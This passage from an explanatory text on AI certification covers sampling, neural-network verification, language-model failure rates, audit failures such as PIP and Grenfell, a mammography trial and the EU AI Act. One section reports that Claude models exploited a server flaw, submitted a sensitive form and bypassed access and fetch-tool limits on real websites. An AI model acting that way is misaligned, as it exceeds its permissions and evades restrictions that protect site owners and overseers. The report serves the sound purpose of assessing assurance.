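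Some hospitals will refuse to share images, and those that agree may have better equipment or more careful staff. The sample then represents only the hospitals willing to share. The tester can report how many refused and compare them with those that agreed on known characteristics, such as size and the age of their machines, but cannot rule out unknown differences.

X-rays from the same hospital resemble each other because they come from the same machines and local population, so a tester who treats them as independent will claim more certainty than the data support. If a sample of *n* cases includes *m* from each hospital, and *r* is the correlation between results within a hospital, the sample carries about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent cases. With a correlation of only 0.05, 400 collapsed-lung cases, 20 from each of 20 hospitals, are equivalent to about 205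 independent cases. Taking ten cases from each of 40 hospitals would raise this to about 276.

The labels used to score the model can also be wrong. ISO/IEC call the label on a test image its "ground truth", but note that it may not match the real-world value. If the radiologists who label the images miss the same faint lung collapse as the model, the test counts the model's answer as correct. A CT scan, which shows the chest in much more detail, would settle most such cases, but not every patient has had one.

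People may also interpret the description of the domain differently. For example, they may disagree about whether "adults whom doctors have not yet treated" includes a patient who had a drain a year ago. Schweighofer and colleagues would ask how an average informed user would understand the description, an approach they borrow from product liability law, where courts ask what an average consumer would expect. People could still disagree about borderline cases, but most X-rays are clearly inside or outside the domain.

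None of these problems is unique to AI. Drug trials also depend on hospitals that agree to take part, and doctors have learned to ask whether the patients in a trial resemble their own. Limiting what the certificate claims is better than abandoning random samples, since images picked by the maker have the same weaknesses and several more. If only 20 large hospitals supplied X-rays, the certificate can state that the result applies to large hospitals, and a small rural hospital can then ask for a test on a few hundred of its own images before it relies on the software.

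## Mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour

A test on a random sample can show that the X-ray model rarely misses a collapsed lung, but it cannot rule out a miss on an image outside the sample. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers often call such a proof a "certificate", but it is quite different from the certificate that a certification body issues.

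If the maker's engineers prove that changing each pixel of one X-ray by up to one grey level would never alter the model's answer, researchers call this proof a certificate. But it covers only that image, the engineers produced it themselves, and nobody has decided whether that much stability is enough for a hospital.

A certification body can still use the proof as evidence, much as it uses a laboratory's test report. A scheme might require the model to be correct and provably stable on a minimum share of X-rays. The assessor would check that the engineers proved the property the scheme requires, for the version on sale, using a reliable program.

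### How a solver proves a property

Formal verification means proving by computer that a system has a stated property. For a neural network, the property is that every input in a given set produces an output that meets a given condition. A program called a solver searches for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. The property is refuted if the solver finds one and proved if it shows that none exists. If the solver runs out of time or its calculations are too rough, the question stays undecided.

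The set usually contains too many inputs to try one by one, so solvers calculate with ranges. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two neurons (the network's basic units) each pass it on unchanged, and the output is one neuron's value minus the other's, which is always 0. A solver that tracks each neuron separately uses only the fact that both values lie between 0 and 1, so it calculates an output range of −1 to 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.6. If the solver splits the input into two ranges, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, it calculates an output range of −0.5 to 0.5 for each, which proves the property.

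More splitting gives tighter ranges but takes longer. The most common type of neuron outputs its total input, or zero if that total is negative, so a solver can also split the problem into cases according to which neurons output zero. With 300 such neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number, so a solver is practical only if it can rule out most of them many at a time.

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with exactly 300 neurons, that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's state and scores five advisories. Researchers wrote ten properties for ACAS Xu in 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition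 allowed about two minutes for each proof.

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because it has only five inputs. Engineers can describe a situation such as "another aircraft is close and straight ahead" as a range of values for each input, and then specify which advisory would be wrong. Nobody can describe "every X-ray that shows a collapsed lung" as ranges of pixel values, so for images researchers usually prove a much narrower property called local robustness, which means that small changes to one given image do not change the model's answer.

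### The 2026 competition

Thirteen solvers took part in the competition, whose main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The networks varied greatly in size, as these examples show:

| Task | Type of network | Parameters (adjustable numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Fully connected | 13,000 |
| Classifying small photos | Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 |
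| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | Convolutional | 60,000 to 262,000 |
| Classifying photos in 200 categories | Residual | 3.6 million |
| Classifying photos (VGGNet16) | Convolutional | 138 million |

The best solver, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of the questions, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The share of networks in use that it could verify may differ, because difficulty depends on the set of inputs as well as on the network. Some of the questions about VGGNet16, for example, allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers in the table had only two or three layers and classified about 60 per cent of their photos correctly.

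Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this makes the network less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5 per cent of small photos correctly. For 66 per cent of the photos, its answer was correct and provably stayed the same when each colour value changed by up to two levels out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of eight levels, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

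Solvers also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from one solver, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such result from the winner. An assessor can check a refutation by running the counterexample through the network. A claim of proof is harder to check unless the solver writes out the proof for another program to verify, which the organisers hope to require eventually. Such written proofs would be especially useful for solvers such as Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months by having an AI model write the code. It came second, with no recorded errors. Many solvers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so their results can differ in cases very close to the limit.

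Collins Aerospace, which supplied the networks for aircraft parts, has a practical reason to take part because makers of safety-critical aircraft functions need strong evidence to get approval from aviation authorities. The properties for its networks include monotonicity, meaning the prediction moves in the expected direction when certain inputs rise.

### Randomised smoothing

For networks that are too large for a solver, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use a method that needs no knowledge of the network's inner workings. It builds a steadier model around the original one. For an X-ray, the steps are:

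1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
2. Run the original model on each copy and count the answers.
3. Take the most common answer as the answer of the new, "smoothed" model.
4. With a fresh batch of noisy copies, calculate a lower bound *p* on the probability that the original model gives this answer.
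5. If *p* is above one half, the smoothed model keeps its answer for every change to the image smaller than the radius *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Such a variable falls below 1.28 about 90 per cent of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

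The formula works because changing the image moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. The share of copies that receive the old answer therefore cannot drop suddenly. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any original model, this share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ) after a change of size *d*. In the example, it is at least 61 per cent after a change of 0.5. The guaranteed share falls to 50 per cent at 0.64, and beyond that another answer could become the most common.

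The distance between an original image and an altered one is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. A distance of 0.64 allows a change of 163 grey levels out of 255 in one pixel, or 16 levels in each of 100 pixels, but it is very little when spread over a whole X-ray. Brightening every pixel of a 1,024 by 1,024 image by one level produces a distance of about 4, far outside the radius. More noise would extend the radius, and larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, but the added noise could also hide the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung.

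The result holds only with a stated confidence, because *p* is estimated from a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and a binomial bound, as in a component test, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of stating a radius that is too large. For *p* to reach 0.9, the original model would have to give the same answer to about 90,300 of the copies. Someone who certified 10,000 X-rays in this way could expect up to about ten false guarantees. With σ = 0.5 and unanimous answers, raising the number of copies from 100 to 100,000 increases the radius only from 0.75 to 1.9.

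On ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 categories, a smoothed model classified 67 per cent of the photos correctly. On 49 per cent, it was both correct and provably stable within a radius of 0.5. For a radius of 3, the best figures were 44 and 12 per cent. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so the hospital would have no guarantee if the X-ray company certified that model but sold the original.

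### Stable answers that are wrong

A proof that a model's answers are stable does not show that they are correct, since even a program that never flagged anything would be perfectly stable. Suppose the X-ray model misses a collapsed lung, and the company proves that changing each pixel by up to one grey level would never alter the answer. The proof is correct, but it means that the model would also miss the collapse on every image altered this way.

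A model can be provably stable on an image it gets wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of images on which the model is both right and provably stable. Suppose a model flags 93 of 100 images of collapsed lungs, and the company can prove stability for 80 of those 93 and for five of the seven misses. The model is provably stable on 85 images, but its certified accuracy on collapsed lungs is 80 per cent. The tester still needs a random sample to draw conclusions about future patients, because each proof covers only one image and small variations of it.

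More stability is not always better. If the permitted change were large enough to erase the edge of the lung, a model whose answer stayed the same would not be using that evidence. A proof that covers changes of only one grey level per pixel gives no assurance about portable X-rays, because a portable machine alters the image by much more than that. Such a proof is more useful against someone who deliberately alters a few pixels to fool the model, which random testing misses.

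### ISO/IEC 24029 and the assessor's use of proofs

The international standard on this subject is ISO/IEC 24029, which covers assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report that gives background on existing methods, according to KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus. Part 2 provides a methodology for formal methods, focusing on how to select, apply and manage them to prove robustness properties (ISO/IEC, 2023).

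The X-ray company would have to select a method that can handle its network. To apply the method, it would have to specify the images and the permitted changes. Good management would include repeating the proofs for version 3.3. A methodology like this makes the evidence easier to assess, but a certification scheme still has to decide which changes the model must withstand, and on what share of images.

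Proofs can also reduce the testing needed, particularly for ordinary software such as the code that sorts the radiologist's list. To show by random testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion runs, a tester would need about three billion runs without a failure, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). If a proof covers all but 1 per cent of the cases that occur in use, the tester can test only that 1 per cent, which takes about 30 million runs. If the proof leaves out less than one case in a billion, no runs are needed. The X-ray model itself would benefit much less, because nobody can write down what a correct answer is for a whole region of possible images.

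### Failure rates of language models

Language models are too large for these solvers, and many companies keep their models' parameters secret. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) therefore put bounds on how often a model fails instead of trying to prove that it never does. Lumos is a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts precisely enough for a computer to sample from it at random.

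One of their tests concerned models that answer questions about pictures of road scenes. For each prompt, the program chose at random what was on the road, a simulator drew the scene, and the model answered a question about it. The program knew the right answer because it had built the scene. After 200 scenes, it calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of correct answers. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model from 2024, the intervals correspond to these failure rates:

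| Question | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | 12 to 22 per cent | 90 to 97 per cent |
| Is it necessary to stop? | 39 to 51 per cent | 10 to 21 per cent |
| Does a building block the route? | 12 to 24 per cent | 9 to 19 per cent |

The high failure rate for right turns in rain needs interpretation because the correct answer was always yes. In one case, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor, which some drivers would call sensible. On the question about stopping, the model did better in rain. A single failure rate for driving in rain would hide this difference.

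Because a computer generates the scenes, the tester can draw a random sample, which is hardly possible with X-rays from real hospitals. But the bound then applies to simulated roads, and the sample does not show how closely they resemble real ones. A change of distribution can matter greatly. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), researchers set confidence thresholds below which five models would not answer, aiming for an error rate of at most 20 per cent on one set of questions. When they used the same thresholds on another set, the error rates exceeded 20 per cent by 1 to 31 percentage points.

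A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. The method in *BEAVER* (2025) calculates firm upper and lower bounds on the probability that the answer to one prompt meets a condition. Chaudhary and colleagues combined it with random sampling of prompts that tried to extract private email addresses. Averaged over ten such tests, Qwen3-4B had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing one. When they drew a single answer per prompt at the default settings, the model revealed an address only 1 to 6 per cent of the time. The figures differ because the default settings do not reflect everything the model could generate, so a certificate would have to state the settings it covers.

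For open-ended answers, somebody also has to judge what counts as a failure. People are slow and expensive, so testers often use another language model as the judge, although it makes mistakes of its own. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for these mistakes by having people check a small sample. If *t* is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags and *f* is the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags, a true failure rate of α leads to a flagged share of

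*f* + (*t* − *f*)α.

Suppose the X-ray company has a language model that drafts radiology reports, and at most 10 per cent of the drafts may contain an error. The judge flags 90 per cent of faulty drafts and 5 per cent of sound ones, so if exactly 10 per cent were faulty, it would flag 13.5 per cent of all drafts. The company estimated the judge's error rates from only 500 drafts that radiologists checked, 50 of them faulty. To keep the risk of approving a bad model at about 5 per cent, Feng and colleagues' formula lowers the pass mark from 13.5 to about 11.7 per cent if the judge reads 10,000 drafts. Most of that reduction comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates, so having radiologists check more drafts would help more than having the judge read another 10,000.

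## What each kind of certificate proves and does not prove

Suppose the X-ray company now has all three certificates, for its management system, for version 3.2 of the software and for the trained model. The hospital's managers still have to decide whether to switch the software on. They need to know whether it is safe to use in their hospital, and each certificate leaves different parts of that question unanswered.

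### From "certified" to "safe to use here"

For this hospital, "safe" could mean that fewer patients with a collapsed lung come to harm while waiting when version 3.2 is switched on than when it is off, and that other patients come to no more harm than before. This claim compares patient outcomes with and without the system at one hospital.

A manager who starts from the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate needs all of these premises:

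1. The company's management system meets the standard.
2. The company developed version 3.2 within the scope of the certificate.
3. The company's targets for version 3.2 are strict enough for this hospital.
4. Version 3.2 meets those targets.
5. The software works as well on this hospital's patients and machines as it did in the company's tests.
6. The hospital's staff respond to flags in a way that gets patients treated sooner.

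The certificate supports the claim that the management system meets the standard, and its scope statement shows whether version 3.2 is covered. The manager needs other evidence of how well the model performs, because the company chose its own targets and the auditors read its test report without testing the model.

A certificate for the software as a system covers more, because an assessor has judged whether the targets suit the intended use and whether the evidence shows that version 3.2 meets them. But the manager has to assume that the scheme's criteria cover everything that could seriously harm patients. A scheme with criteria for reliability, fairness and transparency might have none for what happens when the hospital's network fails and the radiologist's list stops updating. The certificate also applies only if the hospital uses the software as instructed. If the instructions require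 a radiologist on duty at all hours, a small hospital may be unable to follow them.

The component certificate gives the best evidence that the model meets its target, because it rests on a random sample and comes with a margin of error. Its description of the application domain also helps the hospital check whether the result applies to its own patients, for example by looking up how many of the hospital's X-rays come from portable machines and how many show children. However, the manager has to assume that the rest of the software handles the model's scores correctly.

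A certificate issued to the maker cannot establish how the hospital's staff will respond to flags. A certificate for the radiology department, such as the one the American College of Radiology now offers, comes closer to doing so.

| Object | Evidence | Strongest justified conclusion | Typical false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's management system | Interviews and a sample of records | At the time of the audit, the part of the company within the scope managed its AI work as ISO/IEC 42001 requires, as far as the sample showed | "The software is certified to find collapsed lungs reliably" |
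| The X-ray software as a system | Documents, the design, and tests by the maker or the assessor | Version 3.2 met the scheme's criteria for the stated use, at thresholds that the assessor accepted | "The software is trustworthy, whatever a hospital uses it for" |
| The trained model | Results on a random sample from a described population | With 95 per cent confidence, the model in version 3.2 misses fewer than 5 per cent of collapsed lungs in that population | "At least 95 of every 100 patients with a collapsed lung will get treatment sooner" |

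A company may not put the mark of a management system certificate on its products, but it may print a statement about the certificate on the packaging. The statement must name the company, the type of management system, the standard and the certification body, and must not imply that the product is certified. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces these requirements from ISO/IEC 17021-1.

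The rules were clearly written for boxes and labels. Software often has no packaging, and a mark on the login screen would probably count as a mark on the product. Even a correctly worded sentence can mislead a buyer who doesn't know what a management system is.

### PIP's silicone

To sell its breast implants in the EU, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a notified body, an assessment body that a member state has designated. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet the quality standards.

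Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), she argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud by reading PIP's delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown that the company was not using an approved silicone.

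TÜV had to audit PIP's quality system and, for this class of device, examine the implants' design file. Its auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They never inspected PIP's business records or had any implants examined. PIP's founder later admitted that he had told his staff to hide the truth from the auditors.

The court held that the directive then in force placed notified bodies under no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if evidence indicated that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect patients, but it left their liability to national law. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products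 GmbH*, note that this sent the question of liability back to the national courts, which had already disagreed. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French court had found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, while German courts had until then rejected such claims.

So TÜV could follow the rules, as the court read them, without opening an implant. A sound quality system was evidence of sound implants only if PIP's records matched what happened in the factory. Auditing a sample of records works fairly well against carelessness, because a careless company does not know which of its records are faulty and so cannot hide them. If engineers forget 20 of 400 approvals, an auditor may well find one of the gaps, but if they forge those 20, the records will look complete.

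To guard against deception, an assessor needs evidence from sources the company does not control, such as a supplier's invoices, an unannounced visit or a product bought on the market. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices. For the X-ray software, an assessor could take a copy from a hospital that already uses it, check that it is the version in the test report and run it on X-rays that the company has never seen.

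### The cladding at Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. Builders had recently covered the tower with aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, and had put combustible insulation behind them. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) investigated how these products came to be sold for tall buildings.

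Builders could rivet Arconic's panels on as flat sheets, or fold them into shallow trays, called cassettes, and hang them on rails. In fire tests from 2004 onwards, the cassettes, the form used on Grenfell Tower, did far worse than the riveted sheets. Arconic withheld those results from the British Board of Agrément, a body that certifies building products. The Board's 2008 certificate covered both forms and did not distinguish between them in its statements on fire.

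Celotex, which made most of the insulation at Grenfell, relied on a 2014 fire test of a complete wall. It left out the wall's fire-resistant boards when it described the test to customers. Even an honest description would have been of little use at Grenfell, because passing the test showed how the insulation behaved behind cement-based panels, and the builders put it behind polyethylene.

Both manufacturers were dishonest, but an installed product can also differ from the tested one by accident. Suppose the tester examined the X-ray model on original images at a threshold of 0.3. The hospital's archive compresses images before passing them on, and a technician tired of false alarms raises the threshold to 0.5. The model is still the certified one, but nobody has measured how many collapsed lungs it misses with compressed images and the higher threshold.

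A careful description of the object would make such differences easier to notice. An ISO/IEC proposal, numbered 26741, would standardise how AI systems are described for conformity assessment, including their boundaries, intended purpose and operating conditions. The stated justification is that descriptions now vary in structure, terminology and detail, which makes it hard to plan assessments or compare their results. A better description would have given a suspicious buyer something to check, though it would not have stopped Celotex from concealing the boards.

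### Anthropic's certificate and Claude's unintended actions

PIP and Grenfell involved fraud, but a recent case with no suggestion of fraud is harder to classify. Anthropic, which obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White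 House. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These events are consistent with the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess its risks, choose controls and correct failures, but it does not guarantee that a model will never bypass a restriction.

Some facts behind the events could contradict the certificate, depending on its scope. Anthropic lists the certification on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work. If the scope covers only the supply of those products, it may exclude internal evaluations. That exclusion would be questionable, because ISO/IEC require the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and testing a model before release is surely one of those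 processes. ISO/IEC introduced this rule in July 2025, after Anthropic obtained its certificate, but the rule is relevant to later audits. Customers can check the scope on the certificate, which Anthropic makes available on its website.

If the certificate covers evaluations, an auditor could ask whether anyone had assessed the risk of giving a model live web access during a test, who had approved it, and how quickly staff noticed the unintended actions. Anthropic had already published reports on 30 July and 9 September about more serious security incidents, so the auditor could also ask whether the corrections made after those incidents extended to other kinds of evaluation. If Anthropic had no answers, that would be a nonconformity, and Anthropic might lose the certificate if it were serious.

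If a model can misbehave on a government website without contradicting a certificate, as this defence holds, then the certificate was no reason to expect that the model would behave well there. Anthropic's response is consistent with what the standard requires after a failure, but a responsible company without a certificate might have done the same. A customer who wants assurance about the model's behaviour needs a claim that such events could refute, for example that the model bypassed an access restriction in fewer than one of every 1,000 tasks in a specified test.

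### Why component results do not add up

A claim of that kind would still be about the model, so the hospital has to follow an X-ray from the machine to the treatment to learn what happens to patients.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung. Twenty of their images never reach the model because an old portable machine stores them in a format the software ignores. The model flags 95 per cent of the remaining 980, or 931. Radiologists open 80 per cent of the flagged images within 15 minutes, and the others wait because the only radiologist on duty is busy. About 745 of the 1,000 patients therefore get a prompt reading, even though the model performed exactly as its certificate describes.

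By the same arithmetic, a better model that flagged 99 per cent would raise the number of prompt readings to about 776, while the old model would reach 884 if radiologists opened 95 per cent of flagged images in time. A hospital that compared products only by their component certificates would pay for the better model and might overlook how promptly its night shift opens flagged images.

Integration tests can find a fault such as the ignored file format, but people's reactions are harder to predict. Suppose that without the software, radiologists overlook 20 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs, ten among the 950 that the model would flag and ten among the 50 that it would miss. With the software, the flags help them catch eight of the first ten. If they read the unflagged images as carefully as before, they overlook only 12 collapsed lungs. But if they come to trust the software and read unflagged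 images more quickly, they may overlook 25 of the 50 that the model misses, for a total of 27. The model is identical in both cases, so a component test cannot show whether the software makes radiologists better or worse at finding collapsed lungs.

Operating conditions can also undo a good result. HVM Catapult's *Trustworthy AI adoption* (2026), from a network of British manufacturing research centres, describes a camera system that the defence company Thales developed with one of the centres. The system monitors workers as they assemble equipment and checks that the bolts are in place. The model scored 100 per cent in an analysis of which parts of the picture influenced it, because it relied on the bolts and not the background. Its documentation scored 90 per cent.

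Performance fell by 83 per cent in bright light, by 28 per cent at normal contrast and by 98 per cent on images of normal sharpness. The last two results suggest that the training images were unusual in ways nobody had noticed. The documentation did not specify the range of lighting in which the system was meant to work, so a factory could not have checked whether its lamps were suitable. The evaluators concluded that the system was not safe for production without significant improvements.

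The overall score for performance under varied conditions was still 81 per cent, and a buyer who saw only that figure would not have known how much a sunny window could affect the system. The accuracy losses under deliberate attacks were all 33.3 per cent, 66.7 per cent or somewhere in between, which suggests that those tests used very few images. HVM Catapult uses the case to argue for third-party testing, which it offers, although the centre involved was Thales's partner in the project and so not a third party in ISO's sense. But a partner has little reason to exaggerate faults in its own system, which makes the negative verdict more credible.

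### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers can measure the whole arrangement at work instead of testing the parts and trying to combine the results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women who came for breast screening in Sweden to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the usual practice in Europe. In the other, AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and estimated the risk of cancer, which determined whether one or two of them read the image.

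Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. These results reflect radiologists and software working together under ordinary conditions, so they would include any harm from the AI making the radiologists careless.

The trial also had a better way of finding missed cases than most component tests, which depend on radiologists' labels. Gommers and colleagues followed the women until their next screening and counted the cancers diagnosed in between, known as interval cancers. The detection rate is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening.

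| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 338 | 82 | 338 / 420 = 80.5 per cent |
| Without AI | 262 | 93 | 262 / 355 = 73.8 per cent |

The table shows that, in groups of almost equal size, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a 12 per cent drop that could be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have become apparent before the next screening. The trial was not designed to determine whether finding them early saves lives, or whether some were growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

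The trial also does not certify anything. Nobody set a requirement in advance for other clinics to meet, and the trial tested only one AI program and one way of organising the work, in a country with experienced screening radiologists. A clinic that bought the same program but let a single radiologist read every image would be using it in a way the trial did not test. The women had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and the full results came out in January 2026, by which time a maker could have replaced its model several times.

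A trial compares patients' outcomes with and without the software, which is the kind of evidence the hospital's definition of safety requires. The component test of the X-ray model is far cheaper and faster, and it can screen out a bad model before any patient depends on it. It makes sense to run the component test on every version and save a trial for a new way of working.

### Joining product and management certification

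Trials on this scale will remain rare, so designers of certification schemes have looked for a cheaper way to close some of the gaps. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a working draft of the future standard ISO/IEC 42007, proposed "joint certification", in which one body would certify the AI system as a product and another would certify the management system of the organisation that develops, provides or uses it. The product assessor would pay particular attention to the controls in the management standard.

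For the X-ray software, one of those controls might require a second radiologist to check the labels an outside firm puts on the training images. A management auditor would read the procedure and look at a few records. Under joint certification, the product assessor could also pull 200 images from the training data of version 3.2 and have someone relabel them.

The draft records disagreement about this combination. Supporters regard it as the strongest basis for trust in an AI system. Some critics see nothing new in it, because many product schemes already include requirements for the maker's management system, and they fear that another label would confuse buyers. Others object to relying on management systems at all, because a company's own objectives may fall short of what its customers would accept. Still others think the draft gives ISO/IEC 42001 too much prominence, given the EU's own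 legal requirements.

The objection that companies choose their own objectives is right about management certificates on their own. It is much weaker against a joint scheme, because the product requirements can set a minimum detection rate that the company cannot lower. The complaint about labels is fair, but it is more about the name than the substance.

Joint certification would supply several premises the hospital's manager was missing. The product assessment would establish that the targets are strict enough for the intended use and that version 3.2 meets them. The management audit would make it more likely that the hospital's copy matches the one the assessor examined, and that the company will investigate if a radiologist reports a missed case. It would also give some reason to expect the company to take care with later versions, though the draft left open how much an update can change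 the product before it needs a new assessment.

The two halves support each other only if the assessor does both properly. The draft allows a scheme's owner to consider a company's management system when deciding how thoroughly to examine its product. This is sensible for routine matters such as document control. But if the certificate became a reason to test the product on fewer X-rays, the assessor would be relying on the company's good procedures instead of measurements, which those procedures cannot provide.

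In another HVM Catapult case, a research centre examined a program that uses ultrasound to look for flaws in composite materials. The developers tracked every version, responsibilities were clear, and the rules for passing uncertain results to a person worked. However, the model failed on every material except the one it had been trained on. Good management helped to reveal the weakness, but the team would need much more varied data to remove it.

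The PIP case is a reason not to expect too much from combining different kinds of certification. The EU's procedure for PIP's implants already required both an audit of the quality system and an examination of the product's design. Both relied on what PIP chose to present, so combining them added no independent evidence. A joint scheme for AI would need at least one test on data that the maker has not seen, using a copy of the system that the assessor obtained independently.

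ISO/IEC (2026) issued a later draft of ISO/IEC 42007 for public comment in August, and DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, expects the final standard in late 2027. The standard will be guidance, so each scheme's owner can decide how much of it to adopt. One useful suggestion in the 2024 draft is that a certificate should name the system's intended users and uses and, where relevant, uses it is not intended for. A hospital that saw "not for children" on a certificate would at least know not to rely on it for child patients.

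No joint scheme for the maker can cover this hospital's own patients, machines and staff, but the hospital can investigate those itself. It could first run the software for a month without showing anyone the flags. With 1,000 chest X-rays a month, of which 7.5 per cent show a collapsed lung, it would have 75 cases on which to compare the software's flags with its radiologists' findings. It could then switch the flags on in randomly chosen weeks and compare how long patients with a collapsed lung wait for treatment with and without them.

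## How the EU AI Act combines audits, documents and tests

The hospital can run such a trial only once the software is on sale. Before then, the maker will have to show that the software meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024. The Act's main product requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that depends on what a system is for, not how well it works. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, to have a quality management system.

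The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, changed some of the rules on who assesses what, and from what date. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its text.

### Which systems need a notified body

The Act defines conformity assessment more narrowly than ISO does, as demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for such systems (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 43 determines whether the provider may do this alone, which ISO would call a declaration and not a certification, or needs a notified body, as PIP did for its implants.

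| High-risk systems | Examples | Who assesses them |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | Recognising faces in a crowd, inferring emotions | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied suitable standards and chooses to assess the system itself |
| Other listed uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Marking exams, ranking job applicants | The provider |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section A | Medical devices, lifts, toys | Whoever has to assess the product under its own law |

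The biometric group covers systems that identify people at a distance, categorise them by bodily features or infer their emotions. It excludes phones that only confirm their owner's identity, like those the FIDO Alliance's tests are meant for. *Article 43*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, lets providers choose between internal control under Annex VI and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers have this choice only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. The team that rebuilt the emotion-recognition model from an art installation called its work self-certification, but to sell that model under the Act without a notified body, a provider would first need standards that cover all the requirements.

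Notified bodies do not assess systems for the other uses in Annex III, which include education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The Commission can extend Annex VII to these uses. According to Springlex, an online edition of EU law, it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document that conclusion and register the system.

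In products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, AI is high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component, and the product's own law requires third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for the German accreditation body DAkkS, criticise this dependence on older laws, most of which were written without AI in mind. For example, EU law exempts most medical devices made for one particular patient from third-party assessment, including some in the highest risk class. The Act's high-risk requirements therefore do not apply to AI in the exempt devices.

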